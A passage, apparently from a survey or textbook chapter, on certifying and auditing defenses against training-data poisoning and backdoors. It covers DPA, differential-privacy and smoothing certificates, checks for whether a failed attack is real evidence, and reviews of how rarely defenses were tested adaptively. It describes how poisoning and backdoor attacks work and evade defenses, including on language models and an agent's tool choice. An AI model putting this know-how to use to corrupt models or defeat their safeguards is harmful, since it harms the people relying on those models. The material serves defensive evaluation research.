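This holds for any $\theta$ and any poison that passes the filter. Suppose $\theta$ has an average clean loss of 0.03 and the worst accepted example has a loss of 1.5. Then 3% poison cannot push the clean loss above 0.03 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.075. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error on the clean data is at most 7.5%.

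The evaluator searches for the model that minimizes $U$, using the original version of the min-max attack that Koh and colleagues later improved. One run produces an upper bound on the damage and poisoned data that shows how much of that damage is achievable. For a convex loss and a fixed filter, the gap between the bound and the training loss that the poison achieves shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows.

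With filters that used the true class averages, the certified error on MNIST-1-7 was 7%, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. The strongest attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried reached 4%. On Dogfish, the certified error was 10%. On the IMDB reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% despite these filters, and the upper and lower bounds on the loss were far apart. The attack has to use whole-number word counts, but the upper bound ignores this constraint, so the true worst case could lie anywhere between the two bounds.

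The argument assumes that the loss on the training data approximates the loss on new data, which fails if the model overfits, and that the filter discards no clean examples that matter. An evaluator can check both assumptions empirically. The argument also requires a convex loss, which is harder to get around because an attacker might steer a neural network's training into a bad solution that is not the best fit to the data.

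In practice, nobody knows the true class averages, so a defender has to estimate them from data that may include the poison. Against such a defender, an attack with 30% poison raised the error on MNIST-1-7 to 40%, and the same kind of attack raised it to 22% on Dogfish. The 7% limit was correct only for a filter that used the true averages. The certificate held up better at 5% poison or less, where the worst training loss on MNIST-1-7 was 0.12, although the method no longer guarantees that its attacks come close to its upper bound. An evaluator should check that a quoted certificate applies to the filter that will actually run.

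This method also has to run on clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues offer it as a way to compare designs before deployment. With DPA, a defender can calculate the radius from the votes of models trained on possibly poisoned data, because the distance between two datasets is the same in both directions. If the radius is 45 and the attacker made at most 45 changes, models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer.

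### Guarantees from privacy and from noise

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of a computation, which is also what a defender against poisoning wants. In its simplest form, with privacy parameter $\varepsilon$, adding or removing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $R$ changes the factor is at most $e^{R\varepsilon}$. If the defender's randomly trained models choose the leading class with probability $p_1$ and the runner-up with probability $p_2$, the leader stays ahead when

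$$e^{-R\varepsilon}\,p_1 > e^{R\varepsilon}\,p_2, \quad\text{that is,}\quad R < \frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{2\varepsilon}$$

With $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.05$, the answer withstands 14 changes when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but only one when $\varepsilon = 1$. A small $\varepsilon$ requires a lot of noise during training, which lowers accuracy.

DP-SGD, the usual way to train a neural network privately, limits the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise at every step. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives tighter certificates for DP-SGD, measured by how many training examples an attacker adds and removes. The defender has to train many models to estimate the probabilities the certificates depend on, and each additional epoch of training weakens the guarantee.

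The same paper also reports a flaw in an earlier certificate for DP-SGD. The certificate did not account for several of the $R$ poisoned examples landing in the same batch, where their gradients add up and can shift a training step further than one example can. Overlooking this can overstate the defense's robustness. The error was in the proof, so an evaluator who read only the code would not have found it.

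Randomized smoothing began as a defense against test-time attacks. The defender classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority answer, which provably cannot change if the attacker moves the input by less than a certain distance. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains how to extend the idea to poisoning, by treating training and prediction together as one function and adding the noise to the training data. The unit of the guarantee depends on what the noise changes:

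- **Labels.** Noise on the labels gives a certificate in label flips. An early method of this kind reached 175 flips on CIFAR-10 for half of the test images, compared with 392 for SS-DPA.
- **Pixels.** Noise on the images gives a certificate in total distance, added up over the entire training set. Levine and Feizi note that the largest such certificate in an early paper was 2 pixels for 13,007 images of handwritten digits. It also covered only attacks that left the labels unchanged.

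Neither number is comparable to a count of added images, so a claim of "certified robustness to poisoning" is uninformative without its unit.

*Provable Robustness* certifies against backdoors by combining DPA, which splits the training data, with random noise added to the test image. The guarantee holds if the number of changed training examples and the distance the trigger moves the image both stay within set limits. For small triggers, this works without assuming that the trigger is harmless to a clean model.

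Poison can also weaken certificates that were meant for test-time attacks. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) describes a bilevel attack that slightly alters the training images of one class, leaving their labels correct. The attacker aims to reduce the distance that smoothing can certify for that class, so a model might classify an image correctly but have little guaranteed protection around it. The attack works against models trained from scratch with three methods designed to make smoothed models more robust. The certificates remain valid, but the certified distances are smaller. If outsiders can contribute to the training set, a designer who reports these distances for a model trained on clean data should also measure them for a model trained on poisoned data.

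### How loose the certificates are

DPA's proof assumes that one poisoned example is enough to change the vote of any model in the ensemble. If it usually takes three, the defense is about three times as strong as its certificate. In the example with 150 votes against 60, the attacker would have to change the votes of 46 models, which would then take 138 poisoned examples instead of 46.

In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate, rather than assume, how many label flips would change each model's vote to each class. They then find the combination of models that changes the overall result with the fewest flips. Splitting the data among more models made each model's vote easier to change, and the larger ensembles withstood fewer flips. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 10 models withstood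 219 label flips for half of the correctly classified test images, while one of 1,000 models withstood 173. On MNIST, 12 models withstood 356 flips and 1,200 withstood 82.

Levine and Feizi's median of 392 label flips on CIFAR-10 is higher than these figures, and it covers all test images, including those the model gets wrong. But the two studies used different models, so the more useful comparison is within Mohgaonkar and colleagues' experiments, where a hundredth as many models gave a guarantee 26.5% larger.

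In one setting, the certificate and the best attack match exactly. Mohgaonkar and colleagues study very wide neural networks, which behave like a simpler kind of classifier. With two classes and strong enough regularization, the prediction for a test image is the sign of a sum over the training examples, where each term is the example's label (+1 or −1) multiplied by its similarity to the test image. Suppose five training examples contribute 3, 2, 2, 1 and −2, for a total of 6. Flipping the first label brings the total to 0, and also flipping the second brings it to −4, which changes the prediction. No single flip is enough, so the certified radius is exactly one flip, and the same calculation gives the best possible attack.

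A single network of this kind, trained on all of CIFAR-10, kept some certified accuracy at up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the data. Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 1,000 models could not certify anything beyond 500. The result is exact only for infinitely wide networks and approximate for real ones, though the approximation improves with width. The strong regularization can also reduce clean accuracy, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe the loss as small enough for the network to remain competitive.

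*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims for exact answers with ordinary training procedures, including for attacks that change more than labels. The computation required grows quickly with the size of the problem. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that an earlier exact method for label flips was practical only for a few hundred training examples.

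For larger models, an evaluator can only find lower and upper bounds on the amount of poison needed to break the defense. The certificate gives an amount that is provably too little, and the strongest attack gives an amount that is enough. Against DPA, a good attack would use the hash function to target the models whose predictions are easiest to change, since spreading poison evenly over all of them wastes most of it. If the certificate covers 45 examples and the best attack needs 400, the minimum needed is between 46 and 400, and the evaluator should report both bounds.

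### Are certificates too weak to matter?

Nine images are 0.018% of the 50,000-image training set, while the clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 in earlier sections altered 500. Because each altered image can count as two changes, DPA would have to certify 1,000 changes to cover those attacks. Its clean accuracy was also more than 20 points lower. Given these limits, a developer might reasonably prefer an ordinary model and a good filter.

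The weakness comes partly from voting itself. An ensemble of $k$ models cannot certify more than $k/2$ changes, even if all the models agree. Certifying a poison fraction $f$ of the training set therefore requires at least $2f$ models per training example, so each model trains on at most $1/(2f)$ examples. That is 50 examples at 1% and about 17 at 3%, however large the dataset is. The spam filter with a claimed limit of 124 poisoned emails would need 248 models trained on about 17 emails each.

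*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction requires at least $n$ clean examples, no defense trained on $N$ examples can withstand more than a constant multiple of $N/n$ poisoned ones. The paper proves this in several cases but not in general. If the conjecture is true, DPA is already close to the best possible defense, given a learning method that needs as few examples as possible. Successors such as *Improved Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, which trains on larger, overlapping parts, and *Run-Off Election* (2023) report larger radii, but under the conjecture they could improve on DPA only by a constant factor.

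The conjecture also suggests that certificates could become stronger if models learned from fewer examples. The CIFAR-10 results fit this. With 50 labeled images per model, DPA's models had 23% accuracy, while SS-DPA's models, which started from features learned without labels, had 76%. Those features must come from data that the attacker has not poisoned, so the defender relies on a large trusted set of images instead of a small trusted set of labels.

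The main argument for certificates is that only they can end the cycle in which researchers break a defense and designers repair it. This holds for attacks within the certified budget, although the DP-SGD certificate had to be corrected after publication. The cycle continues for attacks that exceed the budget, and there a certified defense needs the same adaptive tests as any other. It may well withstand attacks that its proof does not cover, as diffusion denoising did with existing clean-label attacks.

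A certificate that covers only a small amount of poison matters most where small amounts are dangerous. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) cites a backdoor that needed only 0.01% of the training data. The paper extends certificates from single labels to generated text by counting the training examples an attacker would have to corrupt to change any word in an answer. It also certifies an AI agent's choice of tools when 0.5% of its training data is poisoned. Guarantees at these levels can rule out an attacker who can add a handful of examples, but not one who supplies a tenth of the data.

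## Deciding whether a failed attack shows that a defense works

Most defenses have no certificate, so the evidence for them is that attacks failed. An attack can fail because no poison within the budget would work, or because the evaluator's search missed poison that would. The success rate is zero in both cases, and five checks help to tell them apart. Researchers developed most of these checks for test-time attacks, but they apply to poisoning with small changes. An evaluator should run them in the order below, because the later ones mean little if the attack fails an earlier one.

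### Turning the defense off

The evaluator first runs the attack on a model trained without the defense. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defense does not show that the defense works. Published poisoning attacks often fail this check. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) ran six attacks under the same conditions, with 100 trials each. On undefended networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, five of the attacks succeeded between 0.67% and 2.67% of the time, and the sixth, gradient matching, succeeded 26% of the time.

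Some of these attacks looked strong because their creators tested them in easier settings. When Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created the original setups, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and a related attack, convex polytope, 88%. Neither setup used data augmentation or stochastic gradient descent, which are both standard for training image networks. Adding them reduced the rates to 51% and 19%. A designer who trains with both could wrongly credit the defense with the whole drop. To isolate a defense's effect, Carlini and colleagues recommend removing only the defensive parts of a system and attacking what remains, keeping every other change to the training recipe.

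A failed attack is weak evidence for a defense if the results table has no "no defense" row, or if that row shows a low attack success rate. If an attack succeeds 2.67% of the time without a defense, 20 runs would produce no successes 58% of the time, so a score of 0 out of 20 for the defended model is almost no evidence that the defense works. A no-defense row can also show that a defense does harm. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) includes one and reports that some defenses raised the error.

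### Weakening the defense

An attack that works on an undefended model may still fail against a defended model that is vulnerable. To check for this, an evaluator can weaken the defense until successful attacks must exist, then see whether the attack finds one. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) built such a test for test-time attacks in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. For each test image, they generate many altered copies, some well within the limit on how far an attacker may alter the image and some right at it. They then replace only the last layer of the defended network, training the new one to separate the two groups. The new classifier gives the copies at the limit a different label from the original image, so adversarial examples exist by construction. A sound attack should find an adversarial example almost every time.

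Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defenses, and the original attacks on 11 of them failed it. One attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of images. Its code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing that and increasing the attack from 20 steps to 75 raised that figure to 100%, and the defended model's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

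For defenses that include a detector, Zimmermann and colleagues added an inverted test, in which the attack has to produce examples that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector may pass the ordinary test by luck but should struggle with the inverted one. The original attack on one such defense scored 26% and 63% on the two tests. That attack targeted only the classifier. A new attack that also targeted the detector cut accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

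Passing a test with planted examples is weaker evidence that an evaluation is sound than failing is that it is faulty. Two faulty evaluations passed such a test. One used a sound attack but aimed it away from the model's predicted labels instead of the true labels, so the attack sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. An evaluator should therefore also run a random search, and make the test harder if the random search does nearly as well as the attack.

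The same idea can work for poisoning. To test an attack on a filter, the evaluator can take poison that defeats the undefended model, raise the filter's cutoff until it accepts that poison, and retrain to confirm that the poison still works. The evaluator then runs the attack from scratch against the loosened filter to see whether it finds effective poison. If the defense has an adjustable strength, such as the amount of noise it adds, the evaluator can run the attack with the defense at a quarter, half and full strength. If the defense relies on randomness, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random choices, confirming that the attack succeeds, and then restoring the randomness gradually. A success rate that drops from 90% to 0% at the weakest setting and stays there is suspicious, while a gradual decline is more believable.

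### Raising the budget

Any attack should work if its budget is large enough. With no limit on pixel changes, a poisoner can turn the poisoned images into copies of the target with the wrong label. Geiping and colleagues note that this matches the target's gradient perfectly at every stage of training. The evaluator should therefore raise the poison fraction and the pixel limit past the budget the designer claims to defend against, until the attack succeeds. Success outside that budget shows that the attack can work, but it does not refute the defense.

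If an attack's success rate is zero at 1%, 4% and 16% poison, the attack is probably broken. A success rate that falls as the budget grows is another warning sign, because an attacker with a larger budget can always use only part of it. The defense can also cause such a fall, since Qi and colleagues' backdoors became easier to detect with more poison. In that case the evaluator should report the highest success rate found at any smaller budget, since the attacker can still use that attack.

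### Checking the attack's own objective

An attack minimizes a loss, such as the mismatch between gradients, rather than optimizing the success rate directly, and results tables usually omit that loss. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) identifies six ways this search goes wrong for test-time attacks and provides an automatic check for each. One check tracks the lowest loss so far and flags the attack if at least 1% of the total improvement came in the last ten steps. Another looks for attacks that find a working example but return a later one that fails. Pintor and colleagues found this mistake in the four most widely used software libraries' implementations of a standard attack.

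The table below adapts these checks to poisoning.

| What the attack's records show | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is still falling at the last step | The attack stopped too early | More steps or larger ones |
| Earlier versions of the poison worked better than the final one | The code returns the last version | Keep the best version |
| The loss is low, but the poison fails even on new surrogates | The loss is a poor proxy for success | A different objective |
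| The poison works on the surrogates but not on the victim | The surrogates omit part of the defense | Surrogates trained with the full defense |
| The loss barely moves from any starting point | Gradient masking, or no effective poison exists | Smoothing the defense, or searching without gradients |

Running an attack for more steps does not help if its loss is a poor proxy for the attacker's goal. Tramèr and colleagues found this fault in many of the evaluations they examined, where even a perfect optimizer could have failed. A loss that has leveled off does not prove that the attack has finished, since MetaPoison's poison kept improving long after that point. Pintor and colleagues stress that a defense may still fall to a stronger attack even when none of their six indicators shows a problem.

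### Using more compute

The last check is to repeat the attack with more steps, more random starting points and more surrogates. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and confirming that success does not rise. They argue that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. A table fails this check if it reports only one setting or if success is still rising in the last column, for instance 0%, 5% and 15% with 1, 4 and 16 starting points.

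Evaluators should also use compute to choose which examples to poison. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports that, for backdoor attacks on language models, tests with randomly chosen poison sets can drastically underestimate a defense's vulnerability. Its optimized selection took about 76 GPU-hours for one small benchmark, which many attackers could afford.

### What zero successes can establish

Suppose an attack passes all five checks and still never succeeds against the defense. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of no successes in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

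$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For more than about 20 runs, this is close to $3/n$.

| Independent runs, no successes | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

With 10 runs, the limit is the same as gradient matching's success rate against undefended networks in Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark. That attack could therefore fail in all 10 runs against a useless defense about 5% of the time. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that earlier papers had used 10, 30 or 50 trials per experiment, sometimes with the same pair of classes in every trial. Larger samples take a lot of compute when the defense is slow. Adversarial training on poison, for example, takes 4.5 GPU-hours per model, so 60 victim models take 270.

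The formula also requires independent runs, which repeated runs on the same target are not. For example, in *Witches' Brew*, the attack had a 32.5% success rate against victims that used augmentation, with a standard error of 12.3 points, over 10 targets with 8 victims each. Eighty independent runs would have had a standard error of about 5.2 points, so these 80 gave only about as much information as 15 independent runs. If all 80 had failed, the formula would give a limit of 3.7%, but if success depended entirely on the target, the correct limit would be 26%, the same as for 10 independent runs.

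### Easy and hard targets

Targets differ so much in difficulty that even an accurately measured average success rate can mislead. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used gradient matching to make networks misclassify 100 CIFAR-10 images of planes as each of the other nine classes. They poisoned 1% of the training data and tested each attack on eight victim networks. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the 900 attacks succeeded every time, and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

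Xu and colleagues propose four measures of how vulnerable a target is, none of which requires running an attack. Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of correct predictions for the target image $x_t$, with true label $y_t$, over $M$ clean training runs of $N$ epochs each:

$$\text{EPA} = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (m, n) \text{ for which } f_{m,n}(x_t) = y_t}{M \times N}$$

Here $f_{m,n}$ is the model from run $m$ after epoch $n$. Xu and colleagues used 100 runs of 40 epochs on CIFAR-10. An image that the model classifies correctly throughout training should be hard to poison. The dominant prediction score replaces the true label with the label that the models predict most often, so it also works on unlabeled images.

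The other two measures depend on the wrong label $y_p$ that the attacker wants. The poisoning distance is the smallest single step that makes a clean model, with weights $w_c$, give the target that label:

$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x_t;\, w_c - \eta g) = y_p\}$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the target with the label $y_p$. The budget lower bound $\tau$ uses an earlier theorem to estimate the least poison that could hold a model at those shifted weights. Calculating $\delta$ for all nine wrong labels took 1.3 seconds per image, and calculating $\tau$ took about 30 seconds.

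In each class, Xu and colleagues then attacked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest, using 72,000 runs in total. For planes, the attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA images and 93.83% of the time on the low-EPA ones. Both $\delta$ and $\tau$ correctly identified which of two wrong labels was easier to induce for eight of the ten classes.

EPA separates the extremes better than it predicts individual results. Among 200 randomly chosen plane images, its correlation with gradient matching's success was only −0.14. It also failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, where the low-EPA images were the hardest to poison in three of four tests. Xu and colleagues suggest that their models had learned too little from 500 images per class.

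The study recommends judging attacks by their success on the hardest targets, but a defense should be tested on the easiest ones, because an attacker who can choose among targets will pick those. If several of ten randomly drawn targets are hard, the defense gets credit for attacks that would have failed anyway. The evaluator should therefore include easy (low-EPA) targets and report results on them separately. For 1,135 of the study's 9,000 pairs of images and wrong labels, the clean model already gave the attacker's label. The evaluator should exclude such pairs, since the attack would "succeed" without any poison.

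A larger poisoning budget did not remove the difference. Raising the budget from 1% to 5% increased success on high-EPA images from 63.8% to only 72.5%, while attacks on low-EPA images still succeeded 70% of the time at 0.1%. Xu and colleagues conclude that difficulty is largely a property of the target. That is plausible, but the small increase could also mean that gradient matching uses a larger budget poorly, in which case a stronger attack might succeed easily on some "hard" targets.

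### Mistakes that favor the attacker

An evaluator can also wrongly declare a defense broken, for example by unknowingly leaving its stated threat model. Xu and colleagues point out that replacing clean images with poisoned ones is notably easier than adding poisoned images, so a successful replacement attack does not refute a defense that claims to withstand only additions. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that some "clean-label" attacks produce images that any inspector would reject, including a cat altered beyond recognition. A successful attack with such images does not refute a defense that claims to withstand only natural-looking poison.

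Tuning the attack on the final test is harder to spot. Suppose every version of an attack has a true success rate of 5%, and the evaluator tries 20 versions on 10 runs each. The chance that at least one version succeeds two or more times is 83%, so the evaluator could report a 20% success rate that is mostly luck. Geiping and colleagues avoided this when choosing among random starting points by keeping the poison with the lowest loss on the attacker's own model, without using results from the victim models. If the evaluator does use test results to choose a version, the final test needs new targets and seeds.

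The evaluator may also be attacking a faulty copy of the defense. Carlini and colleagues report that rebuilding defenses for *Obfuscated Gradients* took five times longer than evaluating them, and a mistake in rebuilding can create a weakness that the original lacks. Using the designers' own code and models is safest. Otherwise, the copy should first reproduce the published clean accuracy and the published result against a fixed attack. Contacting the designers also helps. Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the designers of all thirteen defenses they defeated. One team did not reply, and the rest accepted that the attacks worked.

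### A worked audit

Suppose a paper proposes LateDrop, a defense made up for this example, which deletes training images whose loss falls unusually late. The paper claims to "eliminate" clean-label poisoning of CIFAR-10 when the attacker alters up to 1% of the images by at most 16 brightness levels and knows everything except the random seed. LateDrop lowers clean accuracy from 93.5% to 91.8%. The alignment loss below is the objective that gradient matching minimizes, and a value of 0 means a perfect match.

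| Defense | Attack | Poison | Successes | Final alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gradient matching | 1% | 17 of 20 | 0.25 |
| LateDrop | Same poison, unchanged | 1% | 0 of 20 | 0.25 |
| LateDrop at half strength | Adaptive | 1% | 8 of 20 | 0.48 |
| LateDrop | Adaptive | 1% | 0 of 20 | 0.81 |
| LateDrop | Adaptive | 2% | 0 of 20 | 0.80 |
| LateDrop | Adaptive | 4% | 0 of 20 | 0.82 |

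The adaptive attack trains its surrogates with LateDrop and runs for 250 steps from one starting point. Each row covers five targets and four victims per target.

The paper passes the first two checks. The attack works well without the defense, and the adaptive version still succeeds 40% of the time against LateDrop at half strength, so it can partly overcome the defense. The paper fails the budget check because the adaptive attack never succeeds against LateDrop at full strength, even with four times the claimed poison budget. The attack fails there because the poison hardly matches the target's gradient. The alignment loss is about 0.8, and quadrupling the budget did not improve it. Either LateDrop prevents alignment or the search is failing, and the table doesn't show which. The paper also fails the compute check, since it reports only one setting.

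The statistical evidence is also weak. Zero successes in 20 independent runs would put the upper limit on the attack's success rate at 14%, but the runs used only five targets, so the limit could be as high as 45%. The results support the narrower claim that gradient matching usually fails against LateDrop when the poisons are made without knowledge of the defense. The claim about an informed attacker hasn't been tested and could still be true.

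The auditor could next run 1,000 steps from each of eight starting points, keep the poison with the lowest alignment loss, and raise the pixel limit until the attack works. If 250 steps take five minutes, making poison for 60 new targets takes 160 GPU-hours. Training four surrogates and 60 victims with the defense adds 64 GPU-hours, at one hour per run. The auditor should try five targets first to see whether the loss falls. If it stays near 0.8, the auditor should switch to a gradient-free search before running the rest. If it falls to 0.3 and all 60 attacks within the claimed budget still fail, the evidence for LateDrop is much stronger, and the upper limit on that attack's success rate against similar targets is 5%.

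### What to report

A reader can carry out an audit like this only if the paper includes the following:

- Threat model: what the attacker knows, controls and may change. Give the number of poisoned examples as well as the poison fraction, because Schwarzschild and colleagues found that success at a fixed 1% varied with the size of the dataset.
- Attack objective: the loss that the attack minimizes, its final value with and without the defense, and how the evaluator chose among versions of the attack.
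- Compute: steps, starting points, surrogates and GPU-hours, with the attack and the victims' training listed separately.
- Seeds: the number of targets, how the evaluator picked them, the number of victims per target, and raw counts of successes.
- Clean accuracy: the figures with and without the defense, on both clean and poisoned training data.
- Code: the defense, the attack, the trained models and the poisoned data, ideally with a single command that runs the whole defense.

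## How often defenses were published without an adaptive test

Many data poisoning defenses were published without being tested against an adaptive attack. The best figures come from *SoK*, in which Gorka Abad and colleagues examined how the designers of 183 backdoor defenses had tested their methods. There is much less evidence about other kinds of defense.

### A count of 183 backdoor defenses

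Abad and colleagues collected 181 papers published from 2018 to 2025 at nine leading conferences, four in security and five in AI. Of these papers, 135 were from 2023 or later. They added two defenses from other venues, STRIP and Fine-Pruning, because researchers often compare new methods with them. For each paper they recorded the datasets, the attacks, whether the designers tested an adaptive attacker, and what that attacker knew.

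About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, and roughly 77 did not. The share that did was about 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. AI conferences published 133 of the papers and security conferences published 48, so about 60 of the papers without an adaptive attacker came from AI conferences.

In their introduction, Abad and colleagues write that designers "almost never" test defenses against attackers who know how the defense works. Their own count of 58% contradicts this and is the better figure to quote. They are also inconsistent about datasets. In the introduction, they write that designers tested 73% of defenses on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but in the conclusion they write that designers tested 73% only on those two, which is a much stronger claim.

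The 58% is also not the share of defenses that have passed a sound test. Abad and colleagues do not grade the adaptive tests, and they note that considering an adaptive attacker is not enough to show that a defense works. A paper can also "consider" such an attacker without running an experiment. For example, *FL-WBC* (2021), which proposes a defense for models that many parties train together, devotes a section to adaptive attacks. It argues that "no effective attack can be adapted" because the attacker cannot see the honest participants' data, predict which participants the server will choose next, or predict a random matrix that the defense depends on. None of these obstacles rules out an attack, since an attacker can practice on substitute data and average over many random draws, as attackers already do against other randomized defenses.

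Even an adaptive test that was actually run may be weak, as it was for most of the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke. The 58% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of these defenses that were adequately tested against adaptive attacks.

Defenses published without an adaptive test were evaluated only against fixed attacks, which tend to be old. The two most common attacks in the 183 papers were the BadNets patch and Blend, the fixed attacks in Qi and colleagues' comparison. The newest of the five most common dates from 2021. Only 9 papers reported how hard the attacks were for a defender to detect.

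### Nearly 2,800 runs with fixed attacks

Abad and colleagues also ran 16 of the defenses themselves (they give the number as 15 in places). They used five existing attacks, four types of network, three datasets and poison fractions from 0% to 20% of the training set. The attacks included BadNets, Blend, WaNet (which warps the image slightly) and Narcissus (a clean-label attack). The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

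The table shows four of the defenses at 1% poison, averaged over the attacks and networks. NAD tries to erase a backdoor from a trained model, MetaSift picks out a clean subset of the training data, and Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender then replaces. Without an attack or a defense, the networks had 72% to 91% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 58% to 82% on ImageNet.

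| Defense | Attack success, CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Attack success, ImageNet | Clean accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 33.2% | 64.5% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 18.1% | 55.2% | 2.9% | 14.6% |
| Spectral Signatures | 63.5% | 57.9% | 84.6% | 16.0% |
| MetaSift | 22.7% | 12.3% | 0.2% | 70.8% |

NAD was one of the best defenses on CIFAR-100 but left the model unusable on ImageNet, while MetaSift did the reverse. Trap and Replace's 2.9% attack success rate on ImageNet is weak evidence that the defense works, because the model also misclassified most clean images.

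Results also depended on the network and the trigger. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace cut attack success to about 7% on a DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on a vision transformer, a newer architecture. NAD nearly eliminated the simpler triggers on that dataset, but Narcissus evaded most defenses unless they also ruined clean accuracy. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, attack success varied widely by chance for more than half of the defenses.

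These experiments show that a result from one setup may not carry over to another, but they do not measure robustness to adaptive attacks. Abad and colleagues describe some of their attacks as adaptive, but they did not design any of them to defeat a specific one of the 16 defenses. MetaSift scored nearly perfectly on ImageNet against fixed attacks, but an attacker who knew how it chooses its clean subset might do much better. Abad and colleagues also used the default settings from each defense's code, which they acknowledge probably made several defenses look worse than they are.

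They end with eleven recommendations, which amount to the following:

- Release the source code, as about 80% of the papers did.
- Choose varied datasets, networks and attacks, including recent attacks and attacks that hide in different ways, instead of many similar ones.
- Report the running time (about 5% of papers did), the spread over repeated runs, and the effect of the defense on a model with no backdoor.
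- Tune and check the defense on several datasets.
- Test against simple attacks, worst-case attacks and adaptive attackers.
- Study more defenses that act before or during training, and combine general defenses with ones built for a particular application.
- Agree on standard test procedures.

Only one of the eleven recommendations mentions adaptive attackers, and it does not explain how to build an adaptive attack. An appendix adds that designers should always include an adaptive attack, and proposes a public list of baseline results so that researchers do not have to repeat the same runs.

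The review has other limits, most of which Abad and colleagues state. They ran experiments only on images, tested fewer than a tenth of the 183 defenses, and left out journals and smaller conferences. The count also stops before NeurIPS 2025, although NeurIPS had supplied more of the papers than any other conference. The 58% therefore describes leading conferences up to that point, and the share elsewhere could differ.

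### The picture in 2022

In their 2022 survey, Cinà and colleagues sorted more than 70 defenses for image classifiers by the attacks researchers had tested them against. Researchers had tested about fifty against backdoors with a patch as the trigger, but only eleven against semantic triggers, which are natural features such as a smile or sunglasses. They had tested just one against targeted attacks that used bilevel optimization, and none against clean-label poison optimized to raise overall error. They had tested only about a sixth of the defenses against more than one kind of trigger.

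These numbers show which kinds of attack researchers had tried, not how often the attacker knew the defense. For that, the survey lists four adaptive attacks that had broken published defenses. One is Koh and colleagues' attack on data filters. The other three target backdoor defenses:

- Tan and Shokri's attack broke Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and Neural Cleanse.
- An attack by Tang and others broke Activation Clustering, Neural Cleanse, STRIP and SentiNet, which looks for the part of a test image that controls the prediction.
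- An attack by Lin and others broke Neural Cleanse and ABS, which looks for neurons that respond to a trigger.

All three attacks broke Neural Cleanse, and together they broke only six defenses. A new defense outside those six might have been robust, or perhaps nobody had attacked it yet. Cinà and colleagues called for more adaptive attacks on the other defenses.

No one appears to have made a count like Abad and colleagues' for filters, robust training and certified defenses outside the backdoor setting. The 2022 survey covers these defenses but does not record how many designers ran an adaptive test. Individual cases vary too much to suggest a rate. For example, Geiping and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on their own defense, while EPIC was published without one. The share with adaptive tests would also mean something different for certified defenses, because their proofs already cover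 every attack within the budget.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, many parties train one model together without sharing their data. Each party, or client, trains the current model on its own data and sends the change in the weights to a central server, which combines the changes into the next version. Google uses this method to train the model that predicts the next word on its phone keyboard. An attacker who controls some of the clients can poison their data or, with more control, send the server any update. Many defenses therefore try to filter out suspicious updates or limit their influence.

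*On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 such defenses. Almost 40% of the papers tested only against naive attacks, such as sending random noise or flipping the labels, that earlier work had shown to be weak. These attacks ignore the defense, so those papers had no adaptive experiment. The true share of papers without one is probably higher, because designers who used a stronger published attack may not have adapted it. More than 95% of the papers did not test against the strongest attacks available, though some of the defenses may be older than those attacks.

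Khan and colleagues also found that 30% of the papers drew most of their conclusions from the MNIST digits. They illustrated the problem with trimmed mean, a defense that sorts the clients' values for each weight, discards the largest and smallest, and averages the rest. With 20% of the clients malicious, an attack tailored to the defense lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 96.7% on MNIST and from 82% to 50% on CIFAR-10. A designer who used only MNIST could run a tailored attack and still conclude that the defense works.

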